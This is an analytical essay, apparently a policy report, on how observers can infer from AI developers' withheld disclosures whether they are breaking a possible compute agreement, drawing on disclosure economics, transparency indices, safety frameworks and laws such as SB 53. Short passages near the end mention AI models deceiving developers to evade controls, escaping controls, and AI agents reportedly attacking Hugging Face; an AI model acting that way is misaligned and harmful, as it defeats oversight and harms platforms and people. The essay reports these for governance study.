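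The ceiling can be calculated the same way for single items in the index. Nine of the 13 companies published no risk-test results when they released their models, so the ratio for withholding those results is at most 13 ÷ 9, or 1.44. Only one company published no capability results, so the ceiling for that item is 13. Withholding an item that nearly every company publishes could be much more informative, but a rate based on one company out of 13 is a very rough guess, and the true ratio depends on whether violators would withhold the item.

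A developer that keeps to its declared practice gains a little trust. Thirty of the 50 violators and 855 of the 950 compliant developers do this, so the chance that one of these 885 is a violator is 3.4%, down from 5%. The drop is small because most of the violators are in this group too. Averaging 17.4% over the 115 developers that depart from their declared practice and 3.4% over the 885 that don't gives the original 5%, so an observer who reasons correctly can't expect, before looking, that the evidence will make them more suspicious on average.

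The starting belief matters as much as the ratio. With a ratio of 4, an observer who began with a 1% estimate of the chance of a violation ends at 3.9%, and one who began at 20% ends at 50%. Two governments could therefore agree on the ratio and still disagree about whether the developer is probably cheating. They might find it easier to agree on what to do next. A 17.4% chance of violation is a poor basis for an accusation, but it could easily justify asking the developer for an explanation.

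### Several departures at once

Suppose that within one month a developer delays a system card, stops publishing a regular risk report and narrows what its outside evaluators can see. If each departure has a likelihood ratio of 4, an observer who treated them as independent evidence would multiply the ratios to get 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which would raise the observer's probability from 5% to 77%.

Multiplying is correct only if the departures are independent once we know whether the developer is violating the agreement. That is, among compliant developers, one departure must not make another more likely, and the same must hold among violators. Departures often share a cause. A company that has just suffered a theft might tighten everything in the same week, and so might a company with a new head of security. The correct calculation for two departures is

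combined ratio = ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given that the first has happened

If a single decision always produces all three departures together, the second and third follow from the first for violators and compliant developers alike, so each has a ratio of 1 once the first is known. The combined ratio is still 4, and the chance of violation is 17.4%, not 77%.

Most real cases probably fall in between. Suppose that, after one departure, 90% of violators and 60% of compliant developers make a second. The second departure has a ratio of 1.5, the two together have a ratio of 6, and the chance of violation is 24%. Treating the departures as independent would give 46%.

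Dependence can also make a cluster of departures stronger evidence than multiplication suggests. This would happen if innocent departures were usually isolated accidents, while violators had to close several channels at once to hide a project. But the observer would need some reason other than the cluster itself to believe this about violators.

The more items an observer watches, the less it means that a developer has departed on at least one of them. Suppose an observer follows ten disclosures that really are independent, with the same 40% and 10% rates for each. About 65% of compliant developers will depart on at least one, compared with 99% of violators. Learning only that a company has departed somewhere therefore has a ratio of just 1.5 and raises the chance of violation to 7.4%. An observer who checks ten items and reports only the one that changed leaves out the nine that didn't,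 which are evidence of compliance.

### The argument that silence is bad news

The example so far assumes that compliant developers withhold a lot. A well-known argument in economics challenges this assumption. If an honest party could clear itself by speaking, it would, so only parties with something to hide would stay silent. Economists call this unravelling, because silence stops protecting one group after another.

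Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can tell from the size of the box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as it likes but can't lie, because a buyer can count the apples afterwards and enforce a guarantee. If the seller says "at least six", a careful buyer concludes there are exactly six, since a seller with seven could have earned more by saying "at least seven". By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a seller who says nothing has an empty box. A seller who foresees these conclusions will disclose the true number.

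*Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, by Kevin Smith at Stanford, breaks the process into steps. Students have grade averages spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and an employer assumes that any student who stays silent has the average grade of all the silent students. Suppose that at first only students with at least 3.8 disclose their grades. The silent students average 2.9, so anyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by disclosing. Once they do, the average of the silent students falls to 2.45, which gives everyone above 2.45 a reason to disclose, and the average then falls to 2.225. This continues until only a student with exactly 2.0 has nothing to gain from disclosing.

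Milgrom proves a general version, in which a salesman holds several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. Because the salesman could always disclose everything, whatever he chooses to say must leave the buyer with an estimate at least as high as full disclosure would. A buyer who reasons correctly can't be too optimistic on average, just as the observer of 1,000 developers had to average out at 5%. Since the buyer's estimates are right on average and never lower than full disclosure would produce, they can't be higher either, so the salesman's report conceals nothing that matters to the buyer.

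If an agreement capped training compute, the same logic would lead the developer furthest below the cap to publish its figure, then the next furthest, until only developers above the cap stayed silent. Silence would then indicate a violation, because every compliant developer would have published. This conclusion is consistent with Bayes' rule but conflicts with the 85% in the table.

The conclusion depends on several conditions. Milgrom assumes that communication costs nothing and that the buyer can detect any withholding, which in his model means the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Grossman requires claims specific enough for someone else to check later, such as the weight of a diamond but not a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world." The seller must also care more about the buyer's opinion than about anything else disclosure might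 affect. The transparency index suggests that some of these conditions fail badly for AI developers, since very few of them would have stayed silent about compute if unravelling had been complete.

### When disclosure is costly

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 how a cost of disclosure stops the unravelling. His 2001 survey, *Essays on Disclosure*, argues that the most compelling such cost comes from revealing proprietary information. A firm discloses good news only if it is good enough to be worth the cost. A firm with moderately good news keeps quiet, so outsiders can't tell it from a firm with bad news.

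Smith's version gives a simple rule for where disclosure begins. If disclosure costs c, the firm that is just indifferent between speaking and silence has a value T that satisfies

T − c = average value of all firms below T

The left side is what the firm keeps after paying to disclose, and the right side is what outsiders will assume if it says nothing.

In the grades example, suppose that disclosure costs a student 0.3 grade points. The rule gives T = 2.6, so students below 2.6 stay silent, and the employer assumes that they average 2.3. If the cost rises to 0.8, everyone below 3.6 stays silent, and their average is 2.8. At a cost of 1.0 or more, nobody discloses, and the employer's estimate for a silent student is 3.0, the average for all students. Silence would prove that a student had the lowest grade if disclosure had no cost, but it becomes weaker evidence of a low grade as the cost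 rises, and at 1.0 or more it tells the employer nothing. Grossman similarly finds that if disclosure costs more than the difference in value between the best product and the worst, buyers judge all sellers to be the same unless the sellers can distinguish themselves in another way, such as by offering a warranty.

These models usually treat the cost of disclosure as the same whatever the firm has to disclose, an assumption that Smith says is often criticized. It looks doubtful for AI developers. A developer that found a much more efficient training method might build a strong model with a tenth of the permitted compute. It would be the most compliant company in the industry, but rivals could infer from its compute figure that there is a method worth finding. A company that used nearly all the permitted compute with ordinary methods would reveal much less by disclosing its figure. If such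 cases are common, the most compliant developers could have the strongest commercial reason to stay silent, and silence might even be weak evidence of compliance.

Disclosure can also become less harmful to a developer over time. Verrecchia notes that this could explain why managers delay some disclosures that they will eventually have to make. A compute figure for a model released last week may help competitors, while the same figure for a model retired two years ago probably won't. A developer's silence about old information is therefore harder to excuse than silence about new information, at least when the developer no longer uses the same secret.

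### When there may be nothing to disclose

Unravelling also fails if the observer doesn't know whether the silent party has the information. Verrecchia traces this idea to Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), an article on why managers withhold information whose release wouldn't affect their firm's future earnings. Managers can't justify withholding such information by citing commercial harm.

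Now suppose that disclosure has no downside for the students, but one in five has no official grade average and cannot prove that. These students are average as a group, so they raise the average among those who stay silent. Smith's equations then imply that students with grades below about 2.6 will stay silent too. About 45% of the silent students have nothing to show, and 55% are concealing a low grade. The employer treats silence as moderately bad news, assuming an average of about 2.6 for a silent student, which is lower than the overall average of 3.0 but much better than 2.0.

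For many questions about AI, "we don't know" is a believable answer. A company may never have measured the overlap between its training data and its test questions, or tested whether a new model can speed up its own research. Training compute is different, because companies already calculate it. If a company withholds that figure for an innocent reason, it is more plausible that disclosure has downsides than that the company doesn't know the figure.

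An observer needs to know which reason applies, because the same change can affect disclosure differently in each case. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) models a stock market and finds that when managers certainly have information but disclosing it is costly, they disclose more often in a more liquid market, where shares are easier to trade. When investors aren't sure whether managers have the information, greater liquidity can reduce disclosure. A verification body that misjudged the reason could promise confidentiality to a developer whose real problem was that it had kept no records.

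### Do people read silence correctly?

Even where the theory's conditions hold, unravelling happens only if the audience draws a harsh conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this experimentally in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted without knowing anything the sender had withheld. The researchers also asked participants about their beliefs, to compare their actions with what they expected of each other.

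Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about undisclosed information, at least without repeated feedback, so senders who expected a lenient reading had good reason to withhold it.

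The experiment is evidence against assuming that observers will be suspicious enough of silence to deter it. It doesn't show how professional inspectors would behave, since they have training, colleagues and more time. But the finding about feedback seems relevant to them. A participant can play many rounds and see the results, while a verification body might wait years to learn whether a company that refused a request was hiding anything, and might never find out. Inspectors could therefore remain too trusting for a long time, or become too suspicious if their only feedback came from the few violations that someone exposed.

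The theory can also be wrong about the party that holds the information. Smith points out that managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain. They may fear lawsuits for concealing it, or want a reputation for being forthcoming. An AI developer with such motives might report an embarrassing incident that it could have hidden, so an observer shouldn't assume that companies disclose only good news.

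### The public and the inspector

Public disclosure by AI developers meets few of the conditions for unravelling. Disclosure can do a company serious harm, because competitors and copyright lawyers read it too. Readers also can't check most claims about training, so an honest company gains less by making them. And companies decide what to publish with customers, investors and courts in mind, who may care little about compliance with a possible AI agreement. An observer should therefore assign public silence about compute a likelihood ratio close to 1.

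Answers to an inspector could fit the theory much more closely. A confidential answer is less damaging to the developer than a public one, and the inspector may be able to check it against chip records or electricity bills. A direct question also makes withholding easy to detect, because the inspector knows what they asked for and didn't get. If the agreement requires developers to keep a given record, not having it is a weak excuse or itself a breach. A compliant developer also has a reason to answer, because it wants the inspector to conclude that it is complying.

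How much a refusal reveals would still depend on the request, because an inspector who asks for more than honest developers can give will learn very little from being refused. Suppose an inspector asks for the total compute of a training run, in confidence, and 2% of compliant developers and 60% of violators refuse. The likelihood ratio is 30, so a refusal raises a 5% suspicion of violation to 61%. If the inspector instead asks to take away a copy of the model weights, and 95% of compliant developers and all violators refuse, the ratio is 1.05 and the suspicion rises only to 5.2%. These rates are illustrative, like the earlier ones, but the contrast would remain even if they changed considerably.

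Even when answers are confidential, a developer may reasonably fear that a rival state's inspector will leak them. If the developer's own government forbids it to reply, the refusal reveals more about the government than about the company. The condition that withholding be detectable would hold only for sites and training runs that the inspector knows to ask about, since nobody can notice a refusal to discuss a data centre they have never heard of.

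An inspector also lacks the time to read everything. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one shown. A developer that chooses which ten of its thousand training logs to hand over can likewise pick the most favourable. An inspector who chooses the ten logs prevents this, and can also see whether the developer objects to any particular choice.

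Past disclosure helps an observer judge both innocent explanations for withholding, that the developer lacks the information or that sharing it would do too much harm. A developer that has reported a figure every quarter for two years has shown that it has the figure and can tolerate sharing it. If it then stops, it can't just say that the figure is commercially sensitive, because it was presumably just as sensitive before. An innocent explanation has to involve something new, such as a theft, a lawsuit or a change in who reads the reports. The inspector can ask what changed, and can often check the answer without seeing the figure.

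## Is there an industry norm against which one developer can be judged?

The earlier examples had to assume how often compliant developers withhold a given item. An industry norm would supply that number. If almost all of them disclosed the item, one company's silence would stand out. But the 2025 transparency index by Wan and colleagues suggests that AI developers in general vary too much to have such a norm. It gave IBM 95 points out of 100, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. IBM answered all 34 questions about inputs, such as data and compute, while the median company answered 6 and at least one answered none.

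The scores fall into three groups, so the average total of 40.69 doesn't describe a typical company either. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78, the next seven companies averaged 36, and the last three averaged 15. No company scored between 46 and 66. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, also concludes that these differences come mainly from each company's own choices. If so, a company's distance from the average mostly reflects its priorities, whether or not it is breaking an agreement.

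### Comparing similar companies

The obvious remedy is to compare a developer only with similar companies. The index team scored five of the six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for large AI developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). The sixth, Microsoft, declined to take part. The five scores run from 31 to 46, a range of 15 points compared with 81 for the whole sample, and the companies ranked fourth, fifth, sixth, seventh and ninth out of 13. The paper gives two scores each for Anthropic (43 and 46) and Meta (28 and 31). The range given here uses the higher scores because only those produce the published average.

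Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. They know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose, although it may coordinate how they carry out promises to governments.

Two companies can earn the same total by scoring on different indicators, so the team also counted how often each pair got the same result. Anthropic and OpenAI matched on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon and Google on 82. Meta matched no other Forum member on more than 68, but matched Alibaba and xAI on 75 each. The ten pairs of Forum members matched on 74 on average. This average overstates how similar their disclosures are, because two companies that both disclose nothing on an indicator also count as a match. For example, xAI and Midjourney matched on 88, but because each scored only 14 points, they had to match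 on at least 72.

Meta also stands apart in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). On information sharing, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and Meta a D+, while the other five companies received a D or D-. The Forum's members rank at the top here instead of in the middle, partly because the institute didn't grade IBM, Writer or AI21 Labs. It also asked about different things, including companies' positions on AI safety regulation and whether they had endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence.

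An observer could call Amazon ordinary, fairly open or secretive, depending on which companies they compare it with. Its score of 39 points is almost the same as the five Forum members' average of 38. It is slightly above the average of 35 for developers with closed weights, but far below the average of 68 for companies that sell mainly to businesses.

For an agreement about frontier AI, it makes sense to choose a developer's peers by capability, because companies with the strongest models have the most to lose by revealing their methods. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* offers a usable rule. It defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. This standard rises as the field advances, and a company can meet it without joining the Forum.

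Forum membership would be a worse rule than capability. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, the organisation also looks for a proven commitment to safety, which would exclude some of the developers an inspector most wants to judge. A company could also avoid the rule by leaving the Forum. The capability rule is harder to escape, but applying it to an unreleased model would require test results that the developer might be withholding.

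### Comparing one item at a time

Total scores are a poor guide even within a well-chosen group, because an agreement would concern particular facts. Depending on the fact, the normal practice among the five Forum members ranges from never disclosing it to always disclosing it. The table uses the mid-2025 results from Wan and colleagues.

| Item | Forum members disclosing it | Number out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
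| Compute of the final training run | None | 0 |
| Size of the training data | Meta | 1 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 |
| Outside parties hired to evaluate risks | Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI | 3 |
| Safeguards added in later training | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 4 |
| Results of capability tests, at release | All | 5 |

OpenAI and Google say nothing about compute, which is normal for developers in this group. A developer that stopped publishing capability results would be the only one in the group not publishing them. For the items in the middle of the table, there isn't really a norm to judge a developer against.

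Five companies are a very small sample, though. Suppose that a fraction p of compliant frontier developers would disclose an item, and that each decides independently. The chance that five of them all withhold it is (1 − p)^5. If we set this chance at 5%, we get the highest disclosure rate that five silent companies leave plausible at the usual 95% confidence level:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

Even if none of five peers discloses an item, the true disclosure rate could be as high as about 45%. If the developer under suspicion is one of the five, only four peers remain, and the upper bound rises to 53%.

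This uncertainty matters little when all the peers are silent, because the observer learns little from a developer's silence at any disclosure rate up to the upper bound. At that bound, 55% of compliant developers still withhold the item. If every violator withholds it, the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8, and silence raises an initial 5% suspicion to 8.7%. If the true disclosure rate is lower, the suspicion rises by less.

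The uncertainty matters much more when all five peers disclose an item and a sixth developer withholds it. By the same arithmetic, up to 45% of compliant developers might withhold it, and five peers are too few to distinguish that rate from one as low as 2%. If every violator withholds the item, a 45% rate among compliant developers would give a likelihood ratio of 2.2 and raise the suspicion from 5% to only 10%. A 2% rate would give a ratio of 50 and raise the suspicion to 72%.

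The observer would need to see 56 peers all disclose the item to establish that the withholding rate is below the 5.3% needed for even odds, and there are far fewer than 56 frontier developers. The real position is somewhat worse than the formula implies, because these companies watch each other and so don't decide independently. An industry norm drawn from so few companies is therefore only weak grounds for accusing a developer that stays silent, though it can excuse the silence.

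### Has the norm moved?

The average score on the index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the fall as companies becoming less transparent. They may have, but the average scores are a poor way to measure the change.

The index team rewrote most of the test between 2024 and 2025. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were revised, and 9 were unchanged. The team deliberately made several indicators harder to satisfy.

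The index also scored a different set of companies in 2025. Four of the 13 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) were new, and they averaged 21.5 points. The nine that had also taken part in 2024 averaged 49, down from about 55. Their fall of five or six points, which includes the effect of harder questions, is only about a third of the overall fall of 17. The rest comes from changes in which companies the team scored.

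The earlier rise is only slightly easier to interpret. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators as the 2023 edition, although it covered 14 developers instead of 10. The team had searched for public information itself in 2023, but in 2024 it asked companies to submit reports. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, so the public did learn more, largely because the team had asked for it.

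The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30% the following year, according to Stanford CRFM. This is a better sign of growing reluctance than the average score because it doesn't depend on how the indicators are worded, but the team had also contacted a somewhat different set of companies.

The largest drops for single companies need the same caution. Mistral fell from 55 in 2024 to 18 in 2025, but the team scored it on an open-weight model the first year and a closed one the second. Mistral also wrote its own report in 2024 and left the work to the team in 2025, and reports that companies write themselves score about twice as high on average. These changes could explain much of the drop.

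Meta's score fell 29 points, from 60 to 31. Neither explanation applies to Meta, because it wrote its own report and offered an open-weight model in both years. It lost points in all three parts of the index and published no technical report for Llama 4. IBM gained 31 points on the new questions and Writer gained 16, so they didn't lower every score. Meta probably became less open, but the 29-point drop doesn't measure how much less.

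### Developers with little or no public record

Alibaba and DeepSeek got the same result on 88 of the 100 indicators, more than any two Forum members did. But two peers are too few to show a separate Chinese norm, because with only two the upper bound in the calculation above rises to 78%.

American and Chinese practice differ most visibly on safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers say which dangers they test for and what they will do at set thresholds. The five American companies that the Future of Life Institute graded all have one. The institute found none at the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and thought that their ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation. But it also urges France's Mistral to publish a full framework, so the lack of one isn't peculiar to China.

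A review of 30 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) had similarly mixed results. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only one of the five Chinese agents had published any safety framework or compliance standard. But 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and at least 20 of those were not Chinese.

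Chinese developers may also tell their government things they don't publish. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may reflect Western assumptions, and that Chinese companies may have other ways of working with the state. DeepSeek was more open than its American rivals about compute, which matters most for a cap on training runs. It earned 44% of the available points on compute, while Anthropic and OpenAI earned none. An inspector who took American practice as the norm would find DeepSeek unusually open about compute but unusually secretive about safety policy.

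Some companies outside China also ignore questions from outsiders. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists four companies that didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's survey: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. Z.ai answered, although it hadn't replied to the transparency index team in 2025 under its earlier name, Zhipu AI.

Some developers have no public practice to compare. The index team scores only companies that released a model during the year, which leaves out research companies without a product. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded with two others in June 2024, is the most striking example. According to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), SSI has raised about $8 billion and employs roughly 50 people, but in more than two years it has released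 no model, product or paper.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, calls SSI mysterious but doesn't treat its silence as a sign of wrongdoing. SSI said at the outset that its only product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would release nothing before that. Its silence is therefore normal by the standard of its own declared practice.

SSI doesn't keep its work from everyone. NVIDIA (2026) announced in July that it had invested after obtaining "rare access" to SSI's "closely guarded research". The investment isn't evidence of good conduct, because an investor looks for promising ideas rather than treaty violations. But the access does show that SSI can share its research in confidence when it wants to, which would make it harder for SSI to tell an inspector that confidential disclosure was impossible in principle.

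The same deal will let SSI increase its compute about tenfold, and FutureSearch expects the company to reach a frontier-class model around June 2030 without having shown the public anything. Under a compute cap, SSI would be equally likely to stay publicly silent whether it was keeping the agreement or breaking it. An inspector would learn more from chip deliveries, electricity contracts and SSI's answers to direct questions.

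State and military programmes are even harder to judge against a norm, because their closest peers are also secret and an observer may have nothing visible to compare them with. Commercial developers can also become harder to judge if they take on military work. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. A company that takes on classified work gains a lawful reason to withhold more, which makes its civilian competitors a less suitable comparison.

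### When the whole industry moves

Comparing a company with its peers, even a large and well-matched group of them, would not reveal a change that they all made together. For example, if they all published less because they were sharing more information privately, a trend that Partnership on AI has noted, no single company would look unusual.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped safety pledges to pause on their own if they approached dangerous thresholds, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. These pledges concern conduct rather than disclosure, but weakening them creates the same problem for a peer comparison, since each of the four companies looks normal beside the other three.

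A verification body could detect a shift in the industry norm by recording what every developer disclosed when an agreement took effect, then comparing later practice with that record. It would still have to find out why the companies had changed. A new security law could make every compliant developer withhold more at the same time, but companies might also be copying a competitor that had stopped answering questions without consequences.

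## What have developers promised, or been required, to disclose?

Judging a developer against its declared practice requires a dated record of what it has said it will disclose, and to whom. Most of that record now comes from companies' safety frameworks and a few laws that grew out of them. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. In its commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI policy research group GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

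### Anthropic, OpenAI and the others

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in its July 2026 version, commits the company to publishing Risk Reports that explain what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe and what protections are in place, and that assess the overall risk. When Anthropic introduced the reports in February, it promised one every three to six months, according to a passage quoted by AI for Less Suffering. METR has reviewed reports from February and August, which is consistent with a six-month interval.

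It is harder to hold Anthropic to what the reports contain. The company allows itself some redactions, such as details of its training methods and of the organisations it works with. It only "aims" to have independent outsiders review the reports. For highly capable models, it says at least one external expert will review what it publishes, but Anthropic decides when its models count as highly capable.

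One way to reach the threshold is for AI progress to run at double its usual rate, probably because AI is doing much of the research. Progress multiplies from year to year, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain from extra compute and better methods together, a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Readers cannot check the inputs to this calculation, because only Anthropic knows how fast its unreleased models are improving and how much of the improvement is due to AI. Even with internal data, METR disagreed with the company over an earlier threshold.

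Some of Anthropic's policy isn't a promise. The policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It says the roadmap's goals are "not hard commitments" but targets against which it will publicly grade itself. It warns that the goals may change, and it redacts the public version to protect intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. So if Anthropic misses a goal but reports the miss, it has still done what it said it would do.

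Anthropic also revises the policy often. It has issued nine versions, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026. It explains the changes in a public log (Anthropic, 2026), which includes marked-up comparisons for several versions. There is no comparison for February's complete rewrite, but Anthropic published its reasoning for that separately. An observer who quotes the policy without a date could accuse the company of breaking a commitment that it had openly deleted.

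In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi calls flexibility the fundamental design principle of the new policy. GovAI defends the change in its commentary, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments the company won't follow in practice. They can both be right, since a looser promise may be more honest but gives an observer less to test.

When OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it promised to keep publishing its findings under the framework with each frontier model release, and listed six earlier releases for which it had done so. Observers can compare OpenAI's later behaviour with both this promise and its past practice. But OpenAI calls the framework a living document, and AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that the company may adjust its safety requirements if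 a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

According to Aesop Academy (2026), OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework on 29 May 2026, which explains how its practices meet Californian and European rules. The framework covers topics including model reports, security and incident response, and OpenAI expects to update it as regulation develops.

OpenAI has promised to publish its findings when it releases a frontier model, while Anthropic has promised to publish reports on a schedule. OpenAI can therefore keep a powerful model for internal use without breaking its promise. If Anthropic released nothing for a year, an outsider could still notice that a report was missing. Scheduled reports are a more useful baseline now that both companies have much stronger models than the ones they sell.

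Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published frameworks too. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind says it aims to share relevant information with government authorities if a model poses a serious public risk that it hasn't mitigated. Because this is only an aim, a breach would be very hard to prove, and any warning would go to officials rather than the public. The law gives observers a firmer baseline for these three developers.

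### California's minimum

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI appear to qualify.

A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website describing its approach to ten topics, including its danger thresholds, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using its models internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publish the new text, with a justification, within 30 days of any material change.

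The law also requires the developer to comply with its own framework, so its voluntary promises become legal duties. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. Testing a day late can break the law if a company committed to a test every 90 days, but probably not if it committed only to "regular" testing. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic spends on computing in less than 15 minutes, based on Epoch's estimate for the third quarter of 2026. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it.

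Companies can also keep the framework required by law separate from their better-known one. Anthropic says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it addresses SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents, and OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework. So a company could break a promise in its better-known framework without breaking California law, and an accuser needs to check which document contains the promise.

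A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The basic report need only include a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow the framework. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

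SB 53 has already changed what counts as normal. In mid-2025, only two of the five Frontier Model Forum members in the transparency index published risk-test results at release, so it was normal for Google or Meta not to. Since the law took effect in January 2026, it has been illegal for a large developer to assess a new frontier model for catastrophic risk and publish nothing about the result.

But the list doesn't include training compute or model size. A reader can infer at most that a model the developer treats as covered took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. If an agreement capped training runs at 10^27 FLOP, a developer could file a complete and accurate report for a model that used twice the permitted amount.

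### Internal models and incidents

SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a model that only the developer's own staff use triggers no public report. The developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and tells the office about in writing. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

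According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to the bill removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. There are decent reasons to keep these assessments confidential, since describing how a model might escape its developer's controls could help somebody exploit the weakness. But confidentiality leaves outsiders with no baseline for the models that now matter most, because they don't know when summaries are due and can't tell whether one is late.

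Incident reports have clearer deadlines. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The narrow definition covers only four kinds of incident. Two are death or injury caused by theft of or tampering with model weights, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

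The attack on Hugging Face is a hard case for this definition. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, describes hundreds of AI agents attacking the platform for about two and a half days. If nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if the agents' conduct met the test for deception. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it did. The state sued for unfair competition and nuisance.

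The public can't check whether a company has reported an incident, because the reports are confidential too. From January 2027 the office will publish an annual summary with the names removed. The summary might show how many incidents the industry reported that year, but not whether any went unreported.

### Redacting with a reason

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version and keep the full text for five years.

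A redaction that comes with a description and a reason is a better basis for judging a developer than most of what companies offer voluntarily. Suppose a system card notes that the developer removed two paragraphs on how it tested the model's knowledge of viruses, because they would help someone make a weapon. Readers then know roughly what is missing and why, which they could not learn from a general statement that the company omits sensitive information. That lets experts judge whether the reason is plausible, and if the next system card gives a different reason for the same gap, the developer can expect a question about it.

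The five-year rule also matters because it preserves the unredacted text for investigators. The law gives the public no right to see that text, but the Attorney General could presumably seek it in a lawsuit. If a company gave a false reason for a redaction, its own files would contain evidence against it.

The developer has to explain a redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so it can say less if the explanation would itself reveal the secret. Sometimes it would, as METR found when it tried to describe some of Anthropic's redactions. No official has to approve a redaction before publication, so the developer makes the first decision about what needs to be redacted.

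The rule also applies only to text that a developer redacts from documents it publishes to comply with the law. A developer that never includes its training compute in a report has redacted nothing, so it doesn't have to explain the omission. An agreement that borrowed California's rule would therefore need to list the facts developers must report, so that leaving one out counted as a redaction.

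### New York, Illinois and Europe

California's SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026). The report describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the power to check. New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline than SB 53 for reporting incidents, at 72 hours. The report notes that California still has to decide how detailed companies' frameworks should be, and therefore how much they must disclose to comply with SB 53.

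The European Union's AI Act distinguishes more clearly between what developers must tell the public and what they must tell the regulator. Under Article 53, a developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and provide it on request to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The documentation includes the model's architecture, its number of parameters and the computing resources used to train it. The developer must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office.

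The AI Office can therefore ask for the one number that no leading developer publishes. This weakens any claim that no outside authority could hold the figure safely, but it doesn't show that a developer would be as willing to give it to a rival state's inspectors.

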